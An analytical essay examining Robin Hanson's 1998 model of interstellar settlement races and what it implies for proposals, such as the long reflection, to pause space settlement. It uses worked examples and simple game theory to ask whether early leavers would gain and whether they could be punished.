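# Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" and the objection to a coordinated pause on space settlement

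## The proposal to pause before settling space, and Hanson's paper

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* is a 1998 working paper by the economist Robin Hanson about how settlers would spread from star to star. He assumes that many independent groups race outward and that nobody can enforce a claim to places not yet reached. He argues that the groups that expand fastest would then take over the frontier, even if nearly everyone else would have preferred otherwise. Some twenty years later, several philosophers proposed that humanity should not settle other stars until it has thought hard about what to do with them. This would require a pause, meaning an agreement by everyone able to settle other star systems not to do so for a set time or until some condition is met. Hanson's model suggests how a pause might fail, since a single party that leaves early could be enough to break it.

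### The long reflection

The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection, which the philosopher William MacAskill described in a 2018 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing, and would by then have far more intelligence and scientific knowledge than it has now. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend tens of thousands of years debating what is valuable, without moving to the stars or committing to any one kind of civilization. MacAskill hoped that people with very different values could all support this, because none of them would have to give up their own view of the best future beforehand.

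He compared the delay to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. The comparison makes the delay seem short, because 10,000 years out of a billion is the same share as about seven hours out of an eighty-year life.

A worry about moral error motivates the proposal. In a part of the interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill pointed to Aristotle, who devoted himself to ethics and still thought slavery was justified. MacAskill argued that people today probably make equally deep mistakes and cannot see which they are. He concluded that humanity should put a high value on learning more about morality and on keeping its options open while it learns.

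Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *What is existential security* quotes the book's three-phase plan for humanity. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked two open questions: whether humanity is likely to find itself in a situation that warrants a long reflection, and how to carry one out.

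Proponents of the pause have not agreed on its length. Ord wrote of centuries or more, and the institute of perhaps tens of thousands of years. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on these subjects, suggested thousands or millions. MacAskill said "a million years or something" in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. Hanson (2021) quoted the whole range when he attacked the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. These figures differ by a factor of several thousand, which matters a good deal for whether a pause could hold. An agreement lasting a million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, would have to survive far more than the few changes of government expected in a century.

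Settling space is the standard example of a decision to postpone. The Global Priorities Institute uses "spreading to the stars" to illustrate an irreversible decision of immense importance. Pursuers would have little hope of overtaking a craft that left years ago at a large fraction of the speed of light. If that craft founds a colony that sends out craft of its own, nobody may be able to correct the values the settlers carried. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, a state in which nobody can change certain values or institutions any longer. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay discussed below, argues that settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, those who left sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and those who leave today might take factory farming.

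Economists call the benefit of waiting in such a case option value. A planner who expects to learn something relevant soon can gain by delaying an irreversible choice until then. But the institute's researchers added that if the delay lasts for generations, the people who finally choose may have different values from those who decided to wait, and the first generation may doubt whether it should trust its successors.

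### What a delay costs

The usual estimate of what is lost by delaying space settlement comes from Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, started from the fact that stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about $10^{13}$ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power $10^{42}$ computing operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take $10^{17}$ of them. On those figures, each century of delay loses about $10^{38}$ human lives, or $10^{29}$ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is possible, his more cautious estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of over ten trillion potential lives a second.

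Bostrom concluded that raising the chance of ever settling space matters more than settling it sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that present people could cause is tiny by comparison. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A short calculation gives a figure of that size. Let the resources stay usable for $L$ years and let the chance of a good outcome be $p$ without a delay. Suppose that a delay of $D$ years raises the chance by $\Delta$. If value builds up evenly over time, waiting is better when

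$$(p+\Delta)(L-D) > pL.$$

Because $p+\Delta$ cannot exceed 1, any delay shorter than $\Delta L$ passes this test. If $L$ is one billion years and $\Delta$ is 0.01, any delay under 10 million years passes. By the same formula, a long reflection of 10,000 years is worthwhile if it improves the odds of a good outcome by a thousandth of a percentage point, and one of a million years is worthwhile if it improves them by a tenth of a percentage point. MacAskill reasoned along these lines in the podcast, where he called a million years "actually just very little time indeed."

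Bostrom was writing about safety and technological progress, and the step from his argument to a moral pause needs a further assumption: that settling space with the wrong values would be a permanent loss comparable to extinction. That is plausible on his own definition, since he counts as an existential risk anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for failed or flawed expansion of this kind, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

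The formula also shows who would want to break a pause. For a group that is already certain of its values and sees no danger in leaving, $\Delta$ is zero and the entire delay is a loss. Bostrom identified another group with reason to hurry, utilitarians who hold that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, it matters whether people alive today survive long enough to enjoy the results, so these utilitarians would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of people dying of old age first. Both groups could find a pause of 10,000 years unacceptable without being wicked or careless.

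Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA excerpted, argued that people who care most about preventing suffering should not put too much weight on the value of having the option to reflect. He reasoned that if careful and open-minded people end up in charge of the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided. He worried more about futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. An early leaver, meaning a party that launches settlement missions while others keep to the pause, could bring about such a future.

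### The proposal in 2026

MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defined viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one proposal for what that state might be. His provisional list of its features includes very low catastrophic risk, the preservation of a wide range of possible futures, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. It also includes the ability to coordinate to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off. Hanson's model poses a problem for this last feature. A society that fully had this ability could keep a pause, so the difficulty is in acquiring it.

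*For A Deep Reflection*, by one of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, returns to space settlement. It says that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflected. But AI systems that automate intellectual work might get further in a few years than unaided humans would in a millennium, which is why the newer name is "deep reflection". Arel (2025) had already used that term in *Viatopia and Buy-In* for a thorough examination of the considerations that bear on humanity's strategy. *For A Deep Reflection* keeps the central demand that reflection come before expansion, partly because ruthless competition for resources could otherwise destroy most of what is valuable.

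A reader commented on the essay that reflection should continue alongside expansion. The reader argued that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world, in ethics as in other fields. That is a fair objection to thinking in isolation, but settling the galaxy would be a poor test because nobody could undo a bad result.

Shortening the pause for reflection from millennia to years would greatly reduce what is lost by waiting and give people less time to leave early. It would still require everyone capable of leaving to stay put at the same time.

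### Hanson's paper and its purpose

Hanson was addressing a different problem when he announced the paper on 17 March 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. He was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley. The announcement already contains the paper's central claim that unless property rights can be enforced ahead of the settlers, selection will eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. By selection he means that the frontier fills with the fastest lineages, because slower ones fall behind.

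The fullest version of *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is dated 1 July 1998. In it, Hanson (1998) credits the starting point to a comment by Carl Feynman, who had suggested that selection might determine how settlers behave at the frontier in the long run. He also thanks Bostrom and Wei Dai in the acknowledgements, years before either wrote the works mentioned above. In March 1999 Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, told the same mailing list that the paper was at the "revise & resubmit" stage at *Icarus*, a journal of planetary science, meaning that the editors had asked for changes and had not yet accepted it. A copy archived in January 2017 still names no journal, and the text has circulated as a working paper ever since. Its title page gives Hanson's address as George Mason University, which he was due to join only after August 1999, so he seems to have kept editing the file after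 July 1998.

Hanson wanted to predict what interstellar settlers would do and to explain why we see no sign of them, a puzzle astronomers call the Great Silence. He complained that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence relied on astronomers' hunches about society. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, had argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones last long enough to spread. They added that the habit of mutual respect must extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". A pause on settlement would require much the same of humanity. Hanson instead assumed that settlers differ in their values and act on them. He used economic theory to work out which settlers would be at the front of the expansion, and concluded that a wave of them could have passed through our region long ago and left it quiet.

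The "commons" in the title is an economist's term for a resource that many people can use and no user can keep others from using. Each user keeps what they take while everyone bears the loss, so people acting separately tend to use it up. Ord applied the idea to dangerous technology in a Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice* (2020), saying that if one country holds off, others may go ahead and create a similar risk. In Hanson's paper, the commons consists of unclaimed oases, his word for places with concentrated resources, such as star systems. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis and grows a colony there, which can then produce more seeds.

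A member of the mailing list asked what exactly gets burned, since settlers would hardly destroy phosphorus atoms. Hanson answered that settlers use up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If comets served that purpose better than asteroids, a star system might end up with plenty of asteroids and few comets.

Hanson does not discuss a pause in the paper. He asks when our descendants should leave the solar system, but treats that as a matter of timing for settlers who want their lineage to keep up with the frontier. He leaves several subjects for later research, including "property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies".

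### The objection

Applied to a pause, the model suggests the following argument.

1. Many separate parties are able to launch settlement missions.
2. A party that leaves before the others gains territory by doing so.
3. Nobody can stop an early leaver or punish it afterwards.
4. Therefore one early leaver is enough to end the pause.
5. Therefore the frontier goes to those who expand fastest, whatever the people who waited decide.

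Only part of this argument comes from Hanson. He assumes many independent actors with varied aims, but they are colonies in an expansion that has been under way for a long time. He does not assume that many parties on or near Earth will be able to launch. In his model, the first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, and he ignores differences in the resources needed to defend it. That rule does not by itself establish that a head start at the very beginning brings a worthwhile gain.

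The proposal and Hanson's paper differ most on enforcement. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in oases that settlers have yet to reach, and he thinks these rights are especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His assumption doesn't cover a government that inspects launch sites or punishes a mission's backers who stayed at home.

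Hanson's model contains no agreement for anyone to break, so the collapse of the pause in step 4 is entirely an addition to it. The final step does depend on his selection effect, but he derives that effect for a colonization wave that has travelled far enough for slower lineages to fall behind.

The enforcement premise would be false in a world governed by a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world government or any other arrangement with that power. MacAskill touched on the enforcement problem in the podcast when he imagined dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. He said there were questions about whether anyone could enforce such a division into the future, and "some arguments that you can."

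## Hanson's model of a settlement race

Hanson derives the selection effect from a few assumptions about physics and the settlers. Nothing travels faster than light, so people far behind the front can do little to influence it. Technology has matured to the point where further research no longer improves it much. Otherwise, a craft that left later with a better engine could overtake one that left earlier. The settlers are independent, and their aims differ from the start or diverge over generations. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. The expansion has also lasted long enough for small differences in speed to add up.

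Hanson thought these assumptions were reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter that retells the argument without equations, he estimated at least a 5 percent chance that similar assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

### The leading edge

The model follows one colony from its own landing to the landing of its offspring. It uses these quantities:

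- $x$ is the distance a seed flies before it lands, and $v$ is its speed.
- $T$ is the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes $x/v$, which leaves $s = T - x/v$ for growing at the oasis (including the time a seed needs to stop there).
- $R(s)$ is what the colony can spend on seeds after growing for a time $s$, once it has paid for its launching equipment.
- $C$ is the cost of one seed. Faster seeds cost more, and so do harder ones, meaning those that better withstand dust and cosmic rays.
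- $A(bx)$ is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive on average. The factor $b$ measures how quickly seeds fail in flight, and depends on their speed and hardness.

The colony can afford $R/C$ seeds, and one in $A$ of them survives. The number of seeds it delivers to the next stop is therefore

$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C\,A(bx)}.$$

Staying longer raises $G$ because the colony has more resources to spend. Flying farther in the same total time lowers $G$ because the colony has less time to grow and loses more seeds on the way.

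At the leading edge, the outermost front of settlement, nearly every oasis ahead is still free, so any seed that survives the flight can find somewhere to land. A lineage advances at an average speed of $x/T$, which counts its stops as well as its flights. The front moves at the highest average speed that a lineage can keep up without dying out:

$$\max_{x,T,v,h}\ \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1,$$

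where $h$ is hardness.

Competition then pushes $G$ down to exactly 1. If each colony at the front had two surviving offspring, some could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and form the new front. This would repeat until colonies averaged one surviving offspring each. A colony that hurried any more would average fewer than one, and its line would die out.

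A colony at the front may therefore launch an enormous number of seeds and found only one new colony. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson compares this to a plant that scatters thousands of seeds, with an average of one surviving to reproduce.

Because so many seeds would be lost, settlers would devote a lot of resources to making them tougher. If the risk of failure is the same in every light-year, halving it reduces the number of launches needed to its square root, so a million tougher seeds would be enough where a trillion ordinary ones would otherwise be needed.

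### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Hanson. Let $R(s) = (s/10)^{10}$, with $s$ in years, and let each seed take one unit of resources, so $C = 1$. A colony then has enough resources for one seed after 10 years and for 1,024 seeds after 20. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and $A = e^{x/10}$ with $x$ in light-years, so a little under a tenth of the remaining seeds fail in each light-year.

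Setting $G = 1$ gives $x = 100\ln(s/10)$. The time the lineage takes per light-year is

$$\frac{T}{x} = 2 + \frac{s}{100\ln(s/10)},$$

which is smallest when $\ln(s/10) = 1$, or $s = 10e \approx 27.2$. The fastest lineage therefore stays 27.2 years at each oasis, launches $e^{10}$ or about 22,000 seeds, and flies 100 light-years. Each generation takes 227.2 years, and the front moves at 44 percent of the speed of light. A colony that stayed 30 years and flew the same distance would have 2.7 surviving offspring, but its lineage would lose another 2.8 years in every generation.

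A lineage that keeps half its resources for other uses, such as art or comfort, does best by staying 29.1 years at each stop. It can then launch as many seeds as the fastest lineage over the same distance, but it moves about 0.85 percent slower. After 10,000 light-years, or 100 hops, it is 195 years behind.

The penalty for diverting half of a colony's resources to other uses is small because resources in this example grow with the tenth power of time, so a colony can double them by staying only 7 percent longer. Even a lineage that diverted 99 percent of its resources would move only 6.5 percent slower. If colonies grew more slowly, diverting resources would slow them more. In either case, the lag grows with distance. After 10,000 light-years, the lineage that diverts half is still within one hop of the front, but after 100,000, roughly the width of the galaxy, it is almost 2,000 years behind.

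Simulations in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) also found that selection depends on how fast settlers can spread. Each civilization in a synthetic Milky Way had a randomly chosen strategy. Some strategies were parasitic, modeled on species that breed fast, and others were mutualist, modeled on species that do well on remote islands. The mutualists did better when travel between stars was inefficient, and the parasites eventually won when it was fast enough. Because travel that fast takes so much energy, the paper concludes that mutualism is probably the dominant strategy in the galaxy.

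### Behind the front

Most settlers don't stay at the front. Small delays accumulate, and those who fall behind find that others have taken the best oases. In Hanson's model they respond by staying longer at each stop, trying poorer kinds of oasis and using more resources to find out which are still free. They increase in number but fall farther behind with each generation. Hanson assumes they have kept their ancestors' preferences, so they still want to catch up.

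Because the settlers are in a hurry, they pass over anything that grows too slowly. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire in the cosmic commons, which burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A few saplings escape, and he suggests that our solar system might be one.

The settlers in Hanson's model leave many resources unused, though he never estimates what share of the total they consume. He uses the model to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and stellar mass. He argues that collecting them would take too long to be worthwhile for someone in a race. In the worked example, a colony could collect only 27 years of light from a star that may shine for billions of years. The bigger loss in the 1998 paper may be that hardly anyone stays behind to build a lasting civilization with what is left.

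Hanson thinks the most serious gap in this model may be that he has not properly considered slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who could live on resources the first wave ignored. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume the first wave does, since volume grows with the cube of distance. He also leaves for later work the possibility that selection gradually changes the preferences of settlers far behind the front.

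The model also leaves out coordination among colonies, which Wei Dai raised on the Extropians' mailing list in March 1998. He suggested that if settlers cooperated within large regions, the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders, and the interiors might remain relatively untouched. Hanson replied that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but that somebody would have to work out a model to see.

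He returned to the idea in 2008, describing "threads" of cooperating colonists who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Better-performing threads would slowly take over more of the front. This cooperation makes settlers more competitive, whereas a pause would require them to compete less.

### Settlers who wait to spend

Settlers who want something besides speed might still keep up if they put off devoting resources to it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, made this argument in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that set out at around the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could travel at almost full speed until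 they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating the lives they value.

In the meantime, their craft would need to carry only the instructions. Any self-copying probe already needs a vast store of data for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to that store and slow the craft by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. The half-spending lineage in the worked example would arrive about 195 million years late over the same distance, because it spends at every stop.

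If territory were unlimited, even a trillionth would matter, because the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Shulman put the limit at a few billion light-years. Over that range, chance differences in the distance between stars would matter far more than the instructions.

He also argued that selection would act on less variation than it does in biology. Living things make many copying errors, while computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the mistakes. A settler's goals could therefore survive a great many generations unchanged.

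Shulman expected that the Eudaimonians would still burn some of the commons early on, when a slight gain in speed could win many new colonies, but would burn less as the universe filled up. They would have no reason to burn the last oases they reached.

In the comments, Hanson largely agreed. He wrote that people who controlled much of the initial frontier could end up with much of whatever remained unburned, but they would first have to compete as hard as everyone else, and use an oasis for other purposes only after it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this required "a lot of foresight and self-control." One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is a good answer if the settlers can write down what they value before they leave, but proponents of a long reflection doubt that anyone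 can do this yet.

Hanson also referred Shulman to the section "Staying Behind" in the 2008 chapter. There he accepts that a lineage can remain competitive for a long time while occasionally diverting a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front. If a few colonists stayed at each oasis, they would soon develop all the oases. If colonists stayed at only a few oases, their descendants could spread to the deserted ones nearby. Either way, the region behind the front would be "lively and full" instead of burnt out.

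Selection works only weakly against leaving such people behind, so the values that fill the region could be fairly arbitrary. Hanson also assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first residents can keep it indefinitely. Each kind of settler's share of a region would then depend on how many of its ancestors were at the front and how often they left someone behind.

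This is a substantial change from 1998. Together with Shulman's argument, it means that a race need not end with the universe empty or held entirely by people who care only about speed. But it doesn't support a pause, because the patient settlers still have to race. In Shulman's argument, they leave at around the same time as the Locusts. If they waited 10,000 years while the Locusts left at almost the speed of light, they would start about 10,000 light-years behind, a million times the distance they lose because of the extra instructions.

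### Fewer stops

The selection effect also needs many generations, and settlers who can fly directly to distant targets would go through very few. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed sending probes straight from one star system to every reachable galaxy. They imagined taking Mercury apart over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors, which would power the launch of self-copying machines weighing 30 grams each without their rockets. In the most energy-intensive version with machines of that size, about six hours of the sun's output would send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light.

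Each arriving machine would build its own launchers and send probes to every star in its galaxy. In the extreme case, every colony would be at most two steps from the original culture. Armstrong and Sandberg replied to Hanson that having so few steps gives selection far less opportunity to work. They argued that settlers would therefore have no tendency to waste resources, and that a central authority could control the project more easily. In the worked example, the half-spending lineage loses about two years per stop, or about four years over two stops.

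Hanson had ruled out such voyages in 2008 by assuming that no seed could reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one go. The disagreement is therefore mainly about engineering, and dust is an important part of it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would have to leave for one to reach the farthest galaxies. They used an exponential formula like the one for $A$ in the worked example, so the answer is very sensitive to the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous particles, the formula gives more than 700 trillion probes. They acknowledged that a tenfold increase would make it hard for probes to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

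Settlers might also race even if direct flights work. *Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that a probe that arrives alone needs tens of thousands of years to spread across a galaxy. The essay proposes craft that gather material and copy themselves on the way, so that a fleet reaches every part of the galaxy at about the same time. Such a fleet could leave thousands of years after the lone probe and still take most of the stars. Its crews could also improve their engines during the journey. The essay concludes that competition would turn a large share of the universe's resources into rocket fuel.

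A commenter objected that craft must either accelerate anything they pick up to their own speed or stop to collect it, and that both take enormous amounts of energy. The essay's author conceded that craft might have to stop, but thought they could do so rarely. That concession brings the proposal closer to Armstrong and Sandberg's, since fewer stops mean fewer chances for selection.

The same commenter doubted that anyone would use the energy needed for the last bit of speed. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy, and stopping is harder still. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that can stop a 30-gram machine from 80 percent of the speed of light weighs about 14 tonnes at launch, while one that can stop it from 99 percent weighs over a billion tonnes. But over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the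 universe, a craft at 99.9 percent would arrive about nine million years before one at 99 percent. If the first to arrive keeps everything, that lead could justify burning a great deal of fuel. Nobody has shown how much of the total a race like this would consume.

Direct flights reduce the threat that selection poses to the settlers' values, but they make it easier for a small group to break a pause. Armstrong and Sandberg expected that as a civilization's energy supply grew, groups within it would become able to start settling on their own. They mentioned utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and criminals or oppressed people who want to get away. A government might be unable to catch them once they had left. In that case, Armstrong and Sandberg wrote, the best way to prevent escape would be to reach the destinations first and cover most of the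 universe with "police probes", even if the government had no other use for it.

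## Whether leaving early pays, and whether it can be punished

The objection to a pause assumes that a party gains by leaving before the others, and that the others can't punish it enough to outweigh that gain. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what the others can do after it leaves. A simple two-party game makes the possibilities easier to compare.

### Three versions of the choice

Each party can pause or launch. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both launch. The table gives three possible outcomes if one launches and the other pauses. All the numbers are illustrative.

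| Game | Lone launcher gets | Lone pauser gets | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | Launch, whatever the other does |
| Assurance game | 2 | 0 | Do the same as the other |
| Overtaking game | 2 | 2 | Pause, whatever the other does |

The objection depends on the parties being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by launching whatever the other does. Launching gets a party 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other launches. Both therefore launch and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

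In the assurance game, launching alone is worse than pausing together, perhaps because early settlers have poor engines or miss what the others go on to learn. If a party thinks the other will pause with probability $q$, it expects a payoff of $3q$ from pausing and $2q + (1-q)$ from launching, so it pauses only if $q$ is above one half. A pause is harder to sustain with more parties. If twenty parties face these payoffs and a single launch ruins the pause for everyone, each will pause only if it thinks it more likely than not that all nineteen others will hold back. If they decide independently, each has to be about 96 percent reliable.

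In the overtaking game, a party that leaves later can still do as well as the one that left first, so it has no reason to launch early even if it is sure that the other will.

A penalty of more than 1 for launching alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a launch might go unnoticed, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1.

### Reasons to wait

Two results in the 1998 paper count against leaving early. In Result 2, Hanson showed that if seeds face the same risk of failure in every light-year, colonies at the leading edge don't launch until their growth rate has started to fall. A colony waits only when the extra growth is worth more than the lost time. While its growth rate is still rising, each year of waiting is worth more than the last, so a colony that was right to wait until now should keep waiting.

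Result 9 drops the assumption of constant risk. It applies to a travelling wave, meaning settlement that has spread far enough from its origin to move outward without changing shape. Colonies in such a wave also launch only when their growth is slowing.

Hanson applied both results to the solar system. He wrote that settlers who want their descendants to keep up with the front should not leave "in earnest" until growth slows here. So far, growth has sped up over the long run. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson estimated that the human population doubled about every thousand years after the start of farming, and that the economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. He thought another such change might make the economy double every two weeks. On this reasoning, the most competitive settlers would be among the least willing to leave now.

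The results are weaker evidence than they may seem. They apply to the first settlers only if those settlers behave roughly like colonies at the leading edge or in a travelling wave. The model also leaves out technological change and risk aversion, which Hanson thought were especially important at the start of settlement. Growth can also still be fast while it is slowing. In the worked example above, a colony's growth rate falls from the beginning, but the fastest lineage launches while its resources are still growing at about 37 percent a year. Settlers who simply want to get away from everyone else may not care about keeping up with the front.

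Improving technology gives a more direct reason to wait. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered a craft that leaves $d$ years after another but flies faster. If the first travels at speed $v_1$ and the second at $v_2$, both as fractions of the speed of light, the second arrives first on a journey of $L$ light-years when

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d.$$

Increasing travel speed from 0.5 to 0.501 times the speed of light makes up for a delay of about 4 million years on a trip of a billion light-years, but only about two weeks on a trip of 10 light-years.

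A pause of 10,000 years would therefore matter little in a race to distant stars but a great deal in a race to nearby ones. If an early leaver travels at half the speed of light, a party that waited 10,000 years could still beat it across the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, by travelling at just over 52.6 percent of the speed of light. But even at the speed of light, the party that waited could not be first to any star within 10,000 light-years. If the early leaver travels at 99 percent of the speed of light, that radius grows to 990,000 light-years, which covers the whole galaxy.

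Most of what anyone can reach lies far beyond the early leaver's own neighbourhood. The others might not mind very much if it settled that neighbourhood and stopped, but it can use the neighbourhood to go farther.

### Races between unequal parties

Sandberg also worked out who would win a race between two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster. He assumed that nobody can take a place from its first settlers, because the settlers could destroy its resources and leave an invader with a loss.

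The weaker group could send fewer but faster probes, hoping to reach a few good targets first. If the richer group learned of this, it could do the same and still win, although it might have to give up some other targets for a while. The weaker group therefore has a strong reason to keep its plans secret and choose its targets at random.

Sandberg thought that rational groups might all wait until technological maturity, the state that Hanson's model assumes. The richer group would have little reason to leave sooner unless it expected future gains in speed to be smaller than its advantage in resources. But if the weaker group waited, it would lose an open race later, so it might prefer to launch early and in secret.

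The two parties to a pause may therefore be playing different games. The richer one may be able to overtake anyone who leaves, while the weaker one gains by leaving because it expects nothing if it stays. The payoff of 3 each for pausing together depends on a prior agreement about how to share space after the pause, and on the weaker party expecting the richer one to keep its word.

A pause on interstellar settlement would also leave the parties free to compete within the solar system. *How to make the future better* warns that a country with a temporary lead could make its superiority permanent by seizing unowned resources there. By Sandberg's reasoning, that country would then also win the race to the stars. A weaker party that saw this happening during a pause would have more reason to leave with each year.

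Leaving early for nearby stars can make up for a lack of resources. In Sandberg's example, two groups want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. Group 1 has 80 percent of a solar system's resources, spends them on a direct flight at 83 percent of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. Instead, it spreads through the surrounding space, where each cubic light-year holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources, and later pools what it has gathered for a fast flight to the destination. With the best timing, it arrives after 214 years. It arrives first only if it gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years.

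Group 1 loses because it didn't claim the nearby resources itself, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. The example also ignores the time settlers need to turn new territory into usable energy. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. If group 2 needed that long, it would arrive after 254 years at the earliest and lose. But a 40-year delay hardly matters over thousands or millions of light-years.

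This strategy endangers a pause because resources build up quickly. At the density in Sandberg's example, a party that spread out at half the speed of light for a century would reach about 2,100 solar systems' worth of resources, while those who had kept to the pause would still have one.

### How much a race would waste

The payoff of 1 each when both parties launch reflects the fear that a race would destroy much of what the settlers were racing for. Sandberg found that a race need not do this. A solar system has enough resources to launch probes at 87 percent of the speed of light, at which a probe's kinetic energy equals the energy contained in its mass. Going faster takes more energy, but the volume of a region grows with the cube of its width, so the width a group must harvest grows much more slowly than the energy it needs. Launching probes with 100 million times as much kinetic energy,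 about the point at which the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to interfere with them, would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide. He concluded that powering the expansion would use a very small share of the resources it could reach.

He gave two exceptions. Space might be so hazardous that a group has to send enormous numbers of probes for one to get through. Or rivals might already be travelling as fast as anyone can, and could improve their chances only by sending more probes. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets.

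The lottery plausibly describes a race between technologically mature rivals. In a standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it. The first settlers could not waste nearly that much, because they would have only one solar system's resources to spend on competing for a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars. The waste would become large only if their descendants repeated the contest with the resources of whole galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats how much would be wasted as an open question, because nobody knows how quickly settlers could harvest most of a star's energy and use it to launch probes.

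If an uncontrolled race wastes little, most of its harm would come from what the winners do with their territory. That harm is still a serious loss for anyone who thinks humanity needs to reflect before settling space. A party that is sure of its values and expects a fair share of the territory would see much less difference between racing and pausing, so it would be harder to persuade to pause.

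Sandberg warned that nobody can enforce coordination over vast distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste after settlers lose contact with one another. He did not conclude that settlers should be free to leave as they please.

### Catching an early leaver

Whether anyone could punish an early leaver depends partly on when it leaves. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson describes a "crucial era" for coordination, which begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, those who stay behind can send later expeditions that are richer and more advanced, and these can overrun anyone who left without permission. This becomes harder as growth and innovation slow. Once enough settlers with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from home can no longer influence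 them much.

Economic growth makes it easier to catch someone who leaves early. Suppose, for illustration, that an early leaver sets out for a star 10 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, a journey of 100 years. Pursuers who leave 70 years later at 35 percent of the speed of light will arrive more than a year before it. They need about 13 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, not counting the fuel to stop. But an economy that doubles every 15 years will have grown 25-fold in the meantime, so the pursuit would take a smaller share of its output than the original mission did. An economy that had stopped growing would have to give up something else to supply the extra energy.

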